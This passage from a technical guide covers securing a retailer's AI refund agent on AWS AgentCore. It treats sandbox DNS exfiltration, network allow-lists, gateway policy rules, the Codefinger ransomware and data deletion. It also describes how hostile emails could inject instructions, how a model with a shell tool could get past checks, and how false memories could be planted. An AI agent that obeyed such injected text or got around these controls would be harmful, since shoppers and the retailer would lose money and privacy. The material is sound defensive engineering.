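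The lookups exposed any data that code in the interpreter could read. In BeyondTrust's test, this included invented customer records, payment keys and revenue figures in a storage bucket that the interpreter's role could open. An attacker could also send commands back to the code, but first had to get hostile code into the interpreter. A shopper's spreadsheet might provide a way in, because the interpreter runs code that a model has just written, and the spreadsheet might influence what the model writes. Both firms worked in their own accounts, and neither described an attack on a real customer.

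BeyondTrust's page also records how AWS responded. AWS reproduced the problem from the first report within three days and deployed a fix on November 1. On November 17, the day Unit 42 sent its own report, AWS told BeyondTrust it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On December 23, AWS said it would change the description of sandbox mode instead of fixing the behaviour. A week later, it gave the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale.

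BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS blocked the lookups on April 15. Parts of the same page still say that AWS decided against a fix, which could mislead a reader who starts halfway down.

The date of the fix is slightly uncertain. Gebala believed AWS had already tightened the sandbox when Unit 42 published on April 7, but a test on April 26 was too late to confirm this. BeyondTrust's date is probably more reliable because it was in direct contact with AWS. Gebala also wondered whether Unit 42 had described public mode rather than sandbox mode, but this seems unlikely because AWS had reproduced the same behaviour for BeyondTrust, which had set its interpreter to sandbox mode.

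AWS defended itself by saying its services were "operating as expected". Customers wanted to reach S3 from the sandbox, and a program has to look up S3's address before it can connect, but it doesn't have to look up every other name on the internet. After the fix, AWS names still resolved in Gebala's test and outside names did not, so AWS could keep storage working without leaving all lookups open. BeyondTrust doesn't report what the "other factors" were, and they may have justified a delay.

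This was a failure of definition. The customer was responsible for choosing a mode and AWS for operating it, and both could say they had done so. A responsibility matrix that read "AWS isolates the sandbox; customer selects it" would have had an owner in every cell, even though the sealed environment the customer believed it had selected did not exist.

AWS changed the sandbox's description to "limited external network access" and recommended that customers who needed complete isolation use private-network mode with Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, which filters name lookups. Complete isolation became the customer's responsibility, so those who had chosen the sandbox for its isolation now had to build and run a network to get what AWS had originally described. They would have had no reason to reread the description of a setting they had already chosen.

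The retailer can protect itself by specifying what a mode must block rather than naming the mode. A requirement of "no connections to the internet, no lookups of outside names, no access to other companies' storage" gives a tester three things to check, whereas "sandbox mode" gives none. Sandbox mode would fail the third check even today.

### Stronger permissions in a sealed environment

Unit 42 argues that the old description also affected how customers set permissions. Because they trusted the sandbox, customers often gave it powerful roles that they "would never grant" to an interpreter on the public network. This resembles the overcompensation that Sagan described in nuclear security. If Unit 42 is right, an inaccurate description would be worse than none, since a customer who knew that data could leave the sandbox would have given the code access to less of it.

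Unit 42 doesn't say how many customers did this, so "often" is its own judgement. BeyondTrust's more mundane explanation for strong permissions is that AgentCore accepts the same role for an agent, a gateway and a code interpreter. A gateway may need to read stored secrets, but code that adds up spreadsheet columns doesn't. A team in a hurry could easily reuse the gateway's role for all three, without any view about how well AWS had isolated the sandbox.

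The limits on the role should not depend on the network mode. If the refund agent's interpreter had been given a role that could open only one shopper's spreadsheet, or no role at all, the open lookups would have exposed very little.

### Storage outside the company

The April fix left another way out of the sandbox. *Global S3*, by the cloud security firm Sonrai Security, reports that code in sandbox mode can read from and write to other companies' S3 storage, in some cases without using the interpreter's own role. Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents the S3 access and customers use it.

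Sonrai Security also gives the case for AWS leaving sandbox mode as it is. AWS can't know which storage buckets a customer's code needs, and a new restriction could break work that depends on the current behaviour. This is a better argument than the one about lookups, because only the retailer knows where its spreadsheets are. But AWS could let customers supply a list of buckets for sandbox mode, so that the retailer could set the restriction itself. At present the retailer has to move to private-network mode to do that.

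An agent in a private network can reach S3 through a private endpoint with a policy that names the permitted buckets. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* gives an example of a broader policy, which blocks access to any bucket outside the customer's own organisation. The internal platform team might sensibly apply that policy to every private network it runs. Without an exception, though, it would also block the AWS-owned bucket from which agents load their container images, and the application team's agent would fail to start because of a rule the team had never seen. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* tells customers to allow access to that bucket.

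### Lookups from a private network

Private-network mode, which AWS recommends for complete isolation, provides it only if the customer also filters DNS lookups. Gebala ran a code interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet. Connections to google.com timed out, but the DNS lookup still returned an address. Gebala then added a filter that allowed only names ending in amazonaws.com. When the same code ran again, the google.com lookup failed and the AWS services still worked.

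This was one person's test in one region, and Gebala did not try to send any data out. Gebala also maintains a tool for auditing AWS accounts. But AWS confirms that DNS lookups through its resolver bypass the path its Network Firewall inspects, and that customers need DNS Firewall to filter them.

AWS doesn't always mention this. Its guide to network patterns leaves out lookups and says that an agent in a private network with no internet route has "complete isolation", a phrase AWS had to withdraw for the sandbox. The retailer could follow every step in the guide and still have the gap that Gebala found.

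AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a high-severity check that fails any custom code interpreter in public or sandbox mode. The check tests only the mode, so it wouldn't reveal that a private network has no filter. It also conflicts with AWS's statement to BeyondTrust that sandbox mode is "ideal for production workloads that rely on S3 data". The stricter advice seems right for the refund agent, because its interpreter handles files from strangers.

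The filter costs only 60 cents per million lookups, by Gebala's account, and AWS lists it among the "quick wins" that customers should start with. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* explains that it filters only on the name and does not filter other kinds of traffic. Code can also avoid it by sending lookups to a different resolver, if the network has a route to one. Network Firewall can block those lookups, so an agent that needs internet access needs both services.

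Microsoft offers private networking and Google promises to secure the network, but customers can't tell from either statement whether DNS lookups can leave the network or who would have to filter them. If the retailer moved the refund agent to either platform, it could repeat Gebala's test there in an afternoon.

### Rules for the refund agent

The refund agent needs to reach only a few destinations, so it is a good candidate for an allow-list, which blocks every destination not on it.

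| Destination | What needs it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order system | Agent | A security group that permits this system and no other |
| Payments company | Agent, or the gateway if refunds go through one | Network Firewall permits the company's host name |
| Model | Agent | Private endpoint for models on Amazon Bedrock; a host name for a model company's own service |
| Spreadsheet bucket | Code interpreter | Storage endpoint whose policy names the bucket |
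| AWS's image store and logs | Agent | Private endpoints |
| Anywhere else | Nothing | Refuse the connection and the lookup |

The payments company may change its IP addresses without telling the retailer. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* recommends filtering by host name in such cases. AWS has also published instructions for limiting AgentCore to approved domains this way, but describes the method as only the first layer of defence.

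The code interpreter should have its own security group and subnet, because it doesn't need to reach the other services the agent connects to. If it shares the agent's network rules, code from a shopper's spreadsheet will be able to connect to the payments company.

The retailer's two teams have to write the list of allowed destinations together, because the application team knows which destinations the agent needs and the platform team controls the firewall. An unnecessary entry won't cause any errors, so somebody has to test that unlisted destinations are blocked. After each release, a tester can have the interpreter look up a domain name that isn't on the list and confirm that the lookup fails.

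The teams also have to configure the filter correctly. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a published sample agent whose name filter can either log forbidden lookups or block them. Logging first is sensible because it shows which names the agent needs before anyone blocks them. But a filter that only logs doesn't stop anything, and it looks much the same in a matrix as one that blocks. The retailer should name the person who will switch the filter to blocking and set a date for the change.

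Even a perfect allow-list can't distinguish a legitimate refund from an illegitimate one. A 150-dollar refund for a lamp that arrived intact goes to the same host, over the same connection and with the same credential, as one for a lamp that arrived broken, so the firewall allows both. Telling them apart requires a check against the order record or a person who looks at a photograph of the lamp.

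Data can also leave along a permitted path. The agent's answer goes to the backend, which emails it to the shopper. If the model puts Ana's address in a reply to Ben, every network rule will allow it, because the agent is supposed to send replies to shoppers. The model company also receives whatever the harness puts in the prompt, including order details. The retailer can limit the data exposed through both paths by giving the agent less to read. For example, the order system can return the item and price without the street address.

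## Approving the agent's tool calls

The network rules let the refund agent reach the payments company, but they don't limit which refunds it can request. It could request a 5,000-dollar refund, or send 150 dollars to an account that has never been used for a purchase. The retailer wants to allow refunds of up to 200 dollars, and only to the account that paid for the order. Software or a person has to check each call against that rule before any money moves.

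CoSAI cites a car dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar after a customer negotiated with it. An agent with access to a sales system might have completed the sale.

### Four places for the check

| Place | Who writes the rule | Who runs it | What it can see | How it can fail along with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Application team | The model | The whole conversation | A hostile email can override it |
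| Agent's own code | Application team | Application team, inside the session | Everything in the session | A bad release or hostile code in the session can disable it |
| Gateway | Retailer | AWS | The caller's identity, the tool's inputs and, with some rules, earlier calls | The model can supply false inputs |
| Payments service | Payments company, plus any limits it lets the retailer set | Payments company | Its own payment records, but not the email | It accepts any request that carries the retailer's credential and fits its limits |

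A rule in the prompt is easy to add and probably prevents some accidental mistakes, but it offers little protection against prompt injection. AWS contrasts a fixed policy with "a hope about the prompt".

A check in the agent's code is stronger. If the code rejects any amount above 200, a hostile email can change what the model asks for but not the check. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that such checks become hard to audit when a company has them in many tools and services. That matters little for an agent with one payment tool. Other code in the same session is a bigger risk. AWS's managed harness has a built-in shell tool, and a model that can run commands with it might get around the check.

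The payments company's check applies whichever route a request takes, even if a thief sends it with a stolen key. If the company handled the original purchase, it also has its own record of how much the shopper paid and from which account. But the retailer can use only the checks the company offers. The application team should ask whether the company refuses refunds that exceed the original payment or go to a different account, and whether the retailer can set a lower limit.

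The retailer's order system also needs to check the requests it receives. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. TechInformed reports that the MCP specification makes authorization optional, and that the US National Security Agency found that the protocol's security depends on how carefully each developer implements it. An order system that accepts MCP requests therefore can't assume that something else has already checked them.

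### The case for checking outside the agent

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that a check inside the agent's process is the most common kind but structurally the weakest. Both work for Aurite AI, which builds a system that makes these checks from outside the process.

They argue that because an agent chooses its actions while it runs, a check has to examine each call as the agent makes it. A check inside the agent shares a "failure domain" with it, meaning that one fault can break both. The same team also changes both, in the same release and under the same deadline. And if a shopper disputes a refund, a log from the agent's own process is poor evidence of what the agent did.

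They also reject network rules and ordinary gateways. These controls can allow or block a route to the payments service but can't decide which payments the agent may make, because the important details, such as the amount and the recipient, are inside the request.

The paper gives no measurements. Oswal and Cadeddu state that it "is not an evaluation", and their system runs in a small number of private pilots. The argument therefore has to stand on its reasoning, which is only partly convincing for the refund agent:

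- **Shared failure.** A bad release or hostile code can disable both the agent and its check. A fooled model is different, because it can't rewrite a comparison in the code unless it also has a tool for running commands there.
- **The same team.** Moving the rule to a gateway doesn't separate the people. If the application team can edit the gateway rule on release day, it will do so under the same pressure. The retailer would need its internal platform team to approve changes to the rule.
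- **Gateways.** The objection applies to gateways that look only at routes. AgentCore's gateway can read the amount in a refund request.
- **Their own design.** The agent asks an outside service for permission, receives an answer and then "proceeds or does not". As they describe it, the agent's own process still has to obey a refusal. A gateway that forwards the call itself doesn't depend on the agent's obedience.

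Oswal and Cadeddu accept that checks inside the agent are enough when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will need proof of what it did. The refund agent meets only the first condition, because it pays through another company and a shopper or bank may dispute what it paid.

An outside check also has drawbacks. It adds a network trip, a policy decision and a stored record to each action, and if the rule engine is down, the safe response is to refuse every refund. Oswal and Cadeddu report that an agent needs several times as much code under their system as it would without checks, although later agents can reuse most of that code. A managed gateway should save the retailer much of this work. The retailer would do well to use one for the 200-dollar limit and keep a simple comparison in the agent's code as a backup.

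### A gateway rule for refunds

AgentCore's gateway can check tool calls against rules that the customer keeps in a "policy engine". This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once the customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway refuses every tool call that no rule permits. Without one, it checks only whether the caller may log in, as Trend Micro points out. A retailer that forgets to attach an engine will therefore let through refunds of any size, a mistake that is harder to notice than attaching an empty engine, which blocks all refunds.

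This rule would express what the retailer wants:

```
allow a refund when
    the caller is the refund agent
    and the amount is 200 or less
    and an order lookup earlier in this session
        returned the same account

refuse everything else
```

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars to the original account | Refuse |
| 150 dollars to a new account | Refuse |
| 200 dollars to the original account | Allow |
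| 150 dollars to the original account, for a lamp that arrived intact | Allow |

The first two conditions need only the current request, and AWS's older policy language, Cedar, can express them. The third needs a record of earlier calls, which requires Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in 2026. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a similar rule that permits a transfer only to an account the agent looked up within the past hour. The lookup must go through the gateway and be permitted there, or the gateway will have no record of it and will refuse every refund.

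According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule can check who the caller is and what inputs the tool received. The model writes those inputs. The gateway can still check the refund amount reliably, because the payments company pays the same number that the gateway checked, but facts about the order may be wrong. One of AWS's example rules refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the tool call. A fooled model could supply a recent date, and the gateway would allow the refund. The retailer's refund tool should read the date from the order record instead.

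Small mistakes in a rule are easy to miss. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but tests for amounts under 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The same mistake at the retailer would block shoppers who are owed exactly 200 dollars. A tester should try 200 dollars as well as 201. They should also check the units, because a payments tool that counts in cents needs a limit of 20,000.

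AWS can analyse Cedar rules mathematically to find some errors, such as a rule that can never allow anything. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, an extra condition that looked stricter allowed more orders because it narrowed an exception. These tools don't support Dogwood's history conditions, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). If the retailer adds the account condition, it gets a better rule but has to rely more on its own tests.

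### Running totals

A limit on each refund doesn't stop the agent from paying several. Dogwood rules can also cap the total, but InfoQ describes how easily such a cap can fail. If an agent with a 5,000-dollar cap sends three 2,000-dollar transfers at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests instead, makes it refuse the third.

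The total also covers only one session. AWS warns that a caller who chooses the session ID can restart the count by opening a new session, so the limit won't stop a determined caller. The retailer's own software would choose the ID for the refund agent, but a shopper who writes from ten addresses would still get ten sessions, each with its own total. The separate sessions that protect Ana's order from Ben therefore also weaken this control. The payments company or the retailer's own refund tool has to enforce any daily limit across all shoppers.

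The retailer's account structure also affects whether history rules can control the agent. AWS's *Temporal policies* says that the gateway and all its targets must be in the same account and region for these rules to work. If the internal platform team ran one central gateway for agents in separate accounts, an otherwise sensible precaution, it could lose this control.

### Ways around the gateway

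AWS runs the gateway, but the retailer has to make sure that calls go through it.

A customer can put a gateway in front of its agent to control who calls it and screen what they send. AWS warns that the gateway's policies and filters don't apply to calls made directly to the runtime. To block those calls, the customer has to attach a policy to the agent that accepts calls only from the gateway's role and explicitly refuses all others. AWS adds that anyone who can take on that role can still call the agent, so the customer must also restrict who can take it on. Opening a command shell in a session requires a separate permission, which AWS's sample policy doesn't mention.

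The gateway can enforce the refund limit only on refunds that pass through it. If the agent's code can obtain the payments key and the firewall allows it to connect to the payments company, it can issue refunds without going through the gateway. The application team has to keep the key where only the gateway can use it, and the internal platform team has to remove the payments company from the agent's list of allowed destinations. A matrix that read "AWS runs the gateway; application team writes the rule" would leave out both duties. The usual test of sending a 201-dollar refund through the gateway would not reveal the gap, because the gateway would still reject it.

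The gateway can also evaluate every rule correctly without blocking any calls. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two switches, one for each rule and one for the whole policy engine. Both are set to enforce by default. If someone sets the engine to log only, a rule marked "active" can't block a call. The application team could then see its refund limit listed as active when it isn't being enforced, because the internal platform team is still testing the engine.

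| Gap | Who can close it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Callers can reach the agent without its gateway | Application team, for the policy on the agent; internal platform team, for the gateway's role | Call the agent directly from another role and expect a refusal |
| The agent can reach the payments company without the gateway | Internal platform team, for the firewall; application team, for the key | Try a one-dollar refund directly from the session and expect it to fail |
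| The gateway has no policy engine, or the engine only logs | Whoever administers the gateway | Try a 201-dollar refund through the gateway and expect a refusal |

### What the harness does not inspect

A gateway rule checks the agent's actions, but the retailer also has to control the agent's inputs. AWS's managed harness makes the customer responsible for three kinds of content.

| Input | What the harness does | What the retailer should do |
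|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Does not inspect its meaning | Have the backend copy in only the text of the email |
| Model settings | Passes extra settings to the model's supplier unchanged | Remove them from incoming requests |
| Skills | Fetches them and treats them as trusted | Fix the sources, and review both the text and the scripts |

According to AWS, a caller who controls the model settings can switch to another model, replace the credentials on the model request, or try to assume a different role. The role change fails if the execution role has no permission to make it, so the application team should deny that permission.

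The harness fetches skills when a caller invokes it, so someone who can edit the skill's storage bucket or code repository could change the refund agent's instructions without releasing a new version of the agent. A caller can also name different skills in a single request. Shoppers can do neither as long as the backend builds each request itself, but a developer who forwards whole requests from another program would make both possible.

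### Who can reduce prompt injection

The company that trained the model can make hostile text less likely to work. In the 2026 public competition, attacks on the least resistant model succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the most resistant one. The retailer can benefit from this only by choosing its model carefully, and it should test again when it changes models.

The platform provider can supply filters and enforce rules outside the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that the gateway could apply content filters outside the agent's code. The customer still has to choose the confidence score at which a filter blocks a request. A low threshold blocks honest shoppers, and a high one lets more attacks through. AWS suggests logging the scores for days or weeks before enforcing the filter. The gateway also hides from the model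 any tools that its rules would never let the agent call.

The application team decides how much a successful attack can achieve. Suppose attackers send 1,000 hostile emails, each successful email produces one refund, and the competition's lowest and highest rates apply:

| Model's success rate | Improper refunds | Loss with a 200-dollar limit | Loss if each refund is 5,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
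| 0.5% | 5 | 1,000 dollars | 25,000 dollars |
| 8.5% | 85 | 17,000 dollars | 425,000 dollars |

The better model reduces the loss 17-fold, the limit reduces it 25-fold, and together they reduce it 425-fold. The real rates for the refund agent could be quite different. The benefit of the limit is more certain, because it doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled. It does depend on there being only one refund per email, which the retailer would have to enforce with a running total.

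If attacks succeeded at the roughly 15% to 20% rates that the INFUSE benchmark found for undefended agents, the same 1,000 emails would cost the retailer about $30,000 to $40,000, even with the refund limit. Neither set of results shows how much a gateway filter would help, so the retailer shouldn't loosen the limit just because it has turned on a filter.

### Human approval

The retailer could also have an employee approve refunds before the agent pays them. AWS argues that human approval shouldn't be the main control, because it reduces the agent's autonomy and can cause "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests without much thought. AWS sells the alternative and gives no figures, but the work of reviewing every refund is itself a good reason to require approval only for some.

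Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and each review takes two minutes. If 100 refunds are above 100 dollars, reviewing them takes about three hours and 20 minutes. If 300 are above 50 dollars, lowering the review threshold from 100 dollars to 50 increases the work to ten hours, more than one person's working day. An attacker who learns either threshold can avoid review by asking for slightly less.

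CoSAI makes the deploying organisation accountable for the policy on human intervention and for training staff. It asks application developers to build the mechanism for intervention, but in its list for agent platforms it assigns that mechanism to the provider. On AgentCore, AWS can enforce a rule that requires an approval, but the application team has to build the step in which a person gives it. The manager responsible for refund losses should set the refund amount above which approval is required, since that manager can weigh the risk of fraud against the staff time that approvals take. The application team shouldn't be able to raise that threshold on its own.

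The approval also has to match the refund. In one of AWS's examples, the gateway permits a share sale only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. A refund rule could require the same order, account and amount. Without that requirement, an employee's approval of a 120-dollar refund for a broken lamp could release a different payment.

In AWS's example of a single-use approval, an account lookup counts as the approval, but the agent can make that lookup itself. The retailer would have to replace it with a step that only an employee can complete. An approval also counts as used only after a payment has finished, so two refunds sent together might both pass on one approval. The retailer's refund tool can prevent this by giving each approval its own number and refusing to accept the same number twice.

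The employee should see the order record and the shopper's photograph, not just the agent's summary. If a hostile email has caused the agent to offer an improper refund, the email may also have influenced the summary.

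## Encryption and stored data

An employee who approves a refund for Ana's lamp sees her email, her photograph and her order record. Copies of all three can remain in the agent's memory, files and logs long after Ana gets her refund. AWS encrypts nearly all of this data by default, which protects it from someone who steals a disk. The retailer must still decide who may decrypt it and when to delete it.

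### Where the data rests

| Data | Who encrypts it | Who holds the key | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and replies in short-term memory | AWS | AWS or retailer | After 1 to 365 days, as the retailer chooses, or earlier if it deletes them |
| Facts in long-term memory | AWS | AWS or retailer | When the retailer deletes them |
| Session files in AWS's managed storage | AWS | AWS by default | After 14 days without use, or when the team updates the agent |
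| Session files on the retailer's own file system | AWS's storage service, as the retailer configures it | AWS or retailer | When the retailer deletes them |
| Searchable documents and their vector index | AWS | AWS or retailer | When the retailer deletes both |
| Traces and logs | AWS | AWS or retailer | Never, unless the retailer sets a limit |
| Backups | Backup storage, as the retailer configures it | AWS or retailer | When the retailer's backup rules delete them |
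| Prompts sent to an outside model company | Model company | Model company | Under that company's terms |

A vector index stores text as numbers so that a program can search it by meaning. The original documents stay in a separate store. Barking Iguana points out that the customer has to choose an encryption key for each of the two, the index and the document store.

A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, and it can include the text of prompts. AgentCore used to send every agent's traces to one log group for the whole account. According to Classmethod, a cloud consultancy, an update now sends each agent's traces to a separate log group. The retailer can therefore give the refund agent's traces their own encryption key and their own list of readers.

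AWS's *Memory types* warns customers not to put sensitive content in event metadata, the tags attached to items in short-term memory, because a customer's own encryption key does not cover them. If the application team tagged each email with the shopper's address to make the email easier to find, that key would protect the emails but not the addresses in the tags.

Two AWS pages conflict on whether the AgentCore gateway's logs are encrypted by default. *Data encryption* lists them, along with the names of gateways and tools, among the data that AgentCore does not encrypt by default. But the logs go to CloudWatch, and *Data protection in Amazon CloudWatch Logs* states that CloudWatch encrypts every log group. The CloudWatch page is probably right about the logs, because CloudWatch stores them. *Data encryption* may mean only that AgentCore adds no encryption of its own.

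### In transit, at rest and in use

Encryption in transit protects data while it crosses a network. AgentCore uses TLS, the standard that also protects websites, for its connections with callers and with the AWS services it depends on. TLS protects each connection separately. The gateway has to decrypt a refund request to read the amount and convert the request for the payments company, and it then encrypts the request again before sending it on.

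AWS's default does not cover connections that the agent's own code opens. If the retailer's order system is old enough to accept unencrypted requests, the application team has to make sure its code never sends one.

Encryption at rest protects stored data. When the refund agent opens a file, the storage service checks the execution role's permission, decrypts the file with the key and returns readable text. The agent's code doesn't need to change, so a team can use encrypted storage for years without thinking about who else has that permission.

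Data in use is harder to protect, because a program has to work on readable data. Some processors can encrypt a machine's memory, which helps against someone who controls the hardware, but the program still has access to the plain text. AgentCore protects data in use mainly by running separate microVMs and wiping their memory afterwards. There is little protection between programs in the same session. In AWS's managed session storage, for example, a developer can mark a file as private, but AgentCore does not enforce the setting, so any code in that session can open the file.

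### Whose key

By default, AWS encrypts AgentCore data with keys that AWS owns. The customer pays nothing for these keys and can't misconfigure them, but AWS's *Encryption at rest for AgentCore Evaluations* says the customer also can't "view, manage, or audit" their use. For some AgentCore resources, including memories and gateways, the customer can choose a customer-managed key. AWS's key service still stores this key and performs the encryption, but the customer decides who may use it. Google offers the same choice. Microsoft's published division of duties doesn't cover encryption.

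| | AWS-owned key | Customer-managed key |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Customer can't turn the key off | Customer can turn it off, which makes the stored data unreadable |
| Usage records | None for the customer | CloudTrail can log which people, roles and services used the key |
| Separation of duties | Access to the data is enough | A reader can need permission for both the data and the key |
| Cost | Free | Key service charges, and someone to manage the key's permissions |
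| Main way to fail | Nobody at the retailer can see misuse of the key | Someone turns off a key that the agent needs |

Separation of duties is the most useful of these for the retailer. If the internal platform team controls the key and the application team controls the memory store, a developer can't read shoppers' emails just by editing the agent's permissions, because both teams would have to agree to the access.

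Encryption can reduce reliability more than teams expect. CloudWatch needs permission to use the key whenever someone reads encrypted logs, and it can't read them while the key is disabled. If the retailer used one key for everything and disabled it to contain a leak, the agent would probably stop working, and investigators would lose access to the record of what had leaked. Using separate keys for data and logs avoids this. After switching to a new key, the platform team still needs the old one to read existing logs, because AWS leaves them encrypted under the old key.

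AWS suggests considering a customer-managed key if an agent handles personal chats or payment data. The refund agent handles both, so a customer-managed key seems worth the extra effort for its memory and logs.

### Who may decrypt

Neither kind of key stops the refund agent from misusing data it is allowed to read. If a hostile email makes the agent send Ana's address to Ben, encryption helps no more than the network rules did. The order system decrypts the record because the agent has permission to read it, and TLS protects the reply on its way to the backend.

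AWS can truthfully report that it encrypts the data, and the retailer that it manages the key, even if nobody has decided who should be able to use the key. An automated check can make this gap harder to see. AWS's *bedrock-agentcore-memory-encryption-enabled* describes a compliance rule that fails any memory store without a customer-managed key, but a key that every employee could use would meet that condition.

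The retailer's matrix therefore needs a separate row for permission to decrypt, listing which identities have it and why. The agent's role needs to read the current shopper's memories. A developer probably doesn't need to read any real shopper's memories, and a tester can check that developers are refused access by trying to open one with an ordinary developer account.

### The Codefinger attacks

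Encryption can also lock owners out of their own data. In January 2025, criminals who had obtained AWS customers' access keys used a normal feature of S3 to encrypt the customers' files with a key that only the criminals held, then demanded payment. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) named the attacker Codefinger and identified two victims, neither of them a Halcyon customer at the time. Halcyon sells ransomware protection, but AWS confirmed this pattern of attack.

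The feature, SSE-C, lets a customer supply its own encryption key with each request. AWS uses the key but does not keep it. This design is meant for customers who don't want AWS to store their keys, but it also meant that AWS could not unlock the victims' files. AWS logged only a fingerprint of the key, which was not enough to recover the data.

AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* placed the activity in the "customer domain" of shared responsibility, because the criminals had used valid credentials and had not exploited a flaw in AWS. AWS also added automatic defences that it said stopped "a high percentage" of attempts, without giving a figure. It could not stop them all, because it struggles to tell a thief with valid credentials from a customer who wants to encrypt files. AWS asked customers to do the rest:

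| Duty | Who had it in January 2025 | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid long-term access keys that can leak | Customer | Customer |
| Keep a second copy of important data | Customer | Customer |
| Watch for unusual encryption | Both | Both |
| Turn SSE-C off where nobody needs it | Customer | AWS for new buckets and many older ones, customer for the rest |

AWS's position on the first two duties is fair. It can't know which files matter most to a customer, and it already notifies customers when it learns that their keys have leaked. Its position on the last duty was weaker. AWS wrote in *Advanced notice* that SSE-C had offered no practical security benefit since November 2014, when it launched its key management service, yet it left the feature available by default for more than eleven years after that. Turning off an unused feature required no knowledge of a customer's business, and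 neither did requiring a second proof of identity at Snowflake.

AWS began changing the default on April 6, 2026 (*Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026), about 15 months after Halcyon's report. In its advance notice, AWS said the change would simplify customers' encryption options and did not mention the attacks. Halcyon warned that the other major cloud companies offer similar features that criminals could abuse.

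The new default does not apply to every existing bucket. If an account contained any file encrypted with SSE-C, AWS did not change the settings of any of its existing buckets, to avoid breaking applications that use the feature. A company that had kept files that Codefinger had encrypted might therefore have been treated as an SSE-C user and kept the old setting. The retailer's internal platform team should check its older buckets or forbid SSE-C across the organisation.

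The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* sensibly recommended restricting SSE-C, but its advice to enforce encryption for all stored data would not have protected the campaign's victims, because someone who can overwrite an encrypted file can encrypt it again under another key.

The refund agent uses temporary credentials, which avoids what AWS called the root cause, stolen long-term keys. But hostile code in a session could still use the agent's permission to write files until the session ends. If the agent's role can write only to a folder for its own results, an attacker can't use that permission to lock the retailer out of its order records.

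### How long memories last

Suppose Ana asks the retailer to erase her data. The application team deletes her emails from short-term memory, but AgentCore may already have extracted facts from them, such as her address or how she prefers to receive refunds. AWS's *Use short-term memory* explains that deleting an event does not remove the information derived from it, so the team has to delete those long-term records separately.

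AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) announced that developers could send content straight to long-term memory without creating a short-term event. That may reduce the number of copies, but a deletion procedure that works through Ana's stored emails would miss anything sent this way.

AWS requires customers to set an expiry period for short-term memory, but long-term memory has no automatic expiry. *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, an article by AWS staff that HKU SPACE reposted, describes a support agent that treated a billing dispute as active four months after its resolution. A refund agent with the same problem might refund the same purchase twice.

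Old memories are also a security risk. AWS's *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* makes the customer responsible for preventing memory poisoning, in which false or harmful information enters an agent's memory and misleads it later. For example, a hostile email could plant a false memory that a certain shopper never has to send photographs. Encryption would not remove it, but an expiry date would limit how long it could do harm.

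The AWS staff suggest a nightly job that deletes long-term memories after 90 days by default. The job also uses a language model to merge less useful memories into new records, then deletes the originals. A merged record would presumably get a new creation date, so a fact merged on day 60 could remain until day 150, or longer if the job merged it again. The application team could prevent this by copying the oldest original date into each merged record and calculating the record's age from that date.

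Logs may last longest, because the log groups AgentCore creates automatically never expire unless someone sets a limit, according to a GitHub issue about Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. For the code interpreter, AWS has said both that it cleans up a session's data when the session ends and that it retains the data for 30 days. The retailer would be wise to tell shoppers 30 days until AWS clarifies this.

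### Proving deletion

The same AWS staff article includes a program that deletes one user's long-term memories. The program reports how many it deleted and lists any it failed to delete, so an employee can retry them. It does not delete short-term memory, session files or existing logs, so a "success" result covers only one row of the table at the start of this section.

It also writes the user's ID to a log for every memory it deletes. If the log group never expires, the retailer's proof that it erased Ana's data would keep her ID indefinitely. The application team could log a random case number instead and store the link between that number and Ana separately for a limited time.

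AgentCore can also send a record of each memory change, including deletions, to a data stream in the retailer's account. This gives the retailer evidence that doesn't depend on its own deletion program. But if the retailer also uses the stream to copy memories into other databases, someone has to delete Ana's data there too.

AWS recommends keeping old versions of files so that customers can recover from attacks like Codefinger's, but this means Ana's photograph can survive after the team deletes the current copy. The retailer needs a rule that removes old versions after a period long enough to allow recovery from an attack but short enough to honour her request.

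These stores belong to different teams, so one person should be accountable for the whole erasure. That person can test it by inventing a shopper with an address on a made-up street. Writing as the shopper, they email the agent about a broken lamp and later ask for the shopper's data to be erased. Once the longest retention period has passed, they search every store, including the backups, for the street name.

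## Availability, backups and recovery

Providers promise that a service will respond. A retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds also needs it to pay each valid refund once, in the right amount and reasonably soon, and has to arrange most of that itself. Suppose Ana orders two lamps, one arrives broken, and the agent misreads her email and refunds the cheaper, intact one. The month's records show no downtime because every service responded to every request, but the retailer still owes Ana money.

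### What the agreements promise

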